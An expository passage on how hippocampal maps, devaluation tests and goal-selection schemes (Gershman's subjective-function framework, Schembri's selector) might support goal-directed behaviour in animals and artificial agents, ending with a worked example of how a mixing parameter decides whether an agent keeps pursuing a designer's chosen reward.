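Jacob Bakermans and colleagues (2025) studied how the brain might find a route to a goal in a new place without learning it from scratch. In their model, the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, builds its map from reusable parts, such as the direction and distance to a wall or a reward. If a mouse already knows how to go round a wall and how to approach cheese, it can combine the two in a new room and act well immediately. They tested the model against recordings of hippocampal replay, in which neurons repeat patterns from earlier experience. After an animal discovered a landmark, replay seemed to create new responses at places some distance away, as the model predicted.

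Such a map could help Abel and Ho's rat plan a single path to all three cheeses. The hippocampal model explains how an animal can reach a goal but not why it wants to, so it is compatible with any source of reward.

### What an artificial agent would need

To pass a devaluation test, an agent has to predict the outcomes of its actions and keep the value of each outcome separate from the value of the action. Existing model-based methods can do this, as the simulation with the changed food reward illustrates. An agent whose goals vary also needs to represent possible goals and detect when it has reached one. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning can do both for simple goal states, and Davidson and colleagues' reward-producing programs could provide a richer set of goals.

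Choosing goals is the least developed part of the subjective-function framework. Gershman says that it isn't yet a fully worked-out algorithm, and leaves open how well it would cope with a huge number of goals. In a related 2007 system by Schembri and colleagues, a "selector" chose between several learners during a "childhood" phase. Its reward was the chosen learner's prediction error, so it favoured learners that were about to improve. Other systems reward surprise of any kind, which helps them explore but can also attract them to bad surprises, such as a predator.

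A designer who wants a particular result also has to limit the agent's freedom to choose. Suppose Alice wants cheese delivered every day, and Bob knows the route perfectly, so the cheese's value and estimate are both 0.9. Under Gershman's mixed score, the cheese scores $0.9\alpha$, while an unexplored goal with a value of 0.3 and an estimate of 0 scores 0.3. Bob will keep fetching the cheese only if $\alpha$ is above one third. Below that, he will switch to the unexplored goal, even though its value is much lower.
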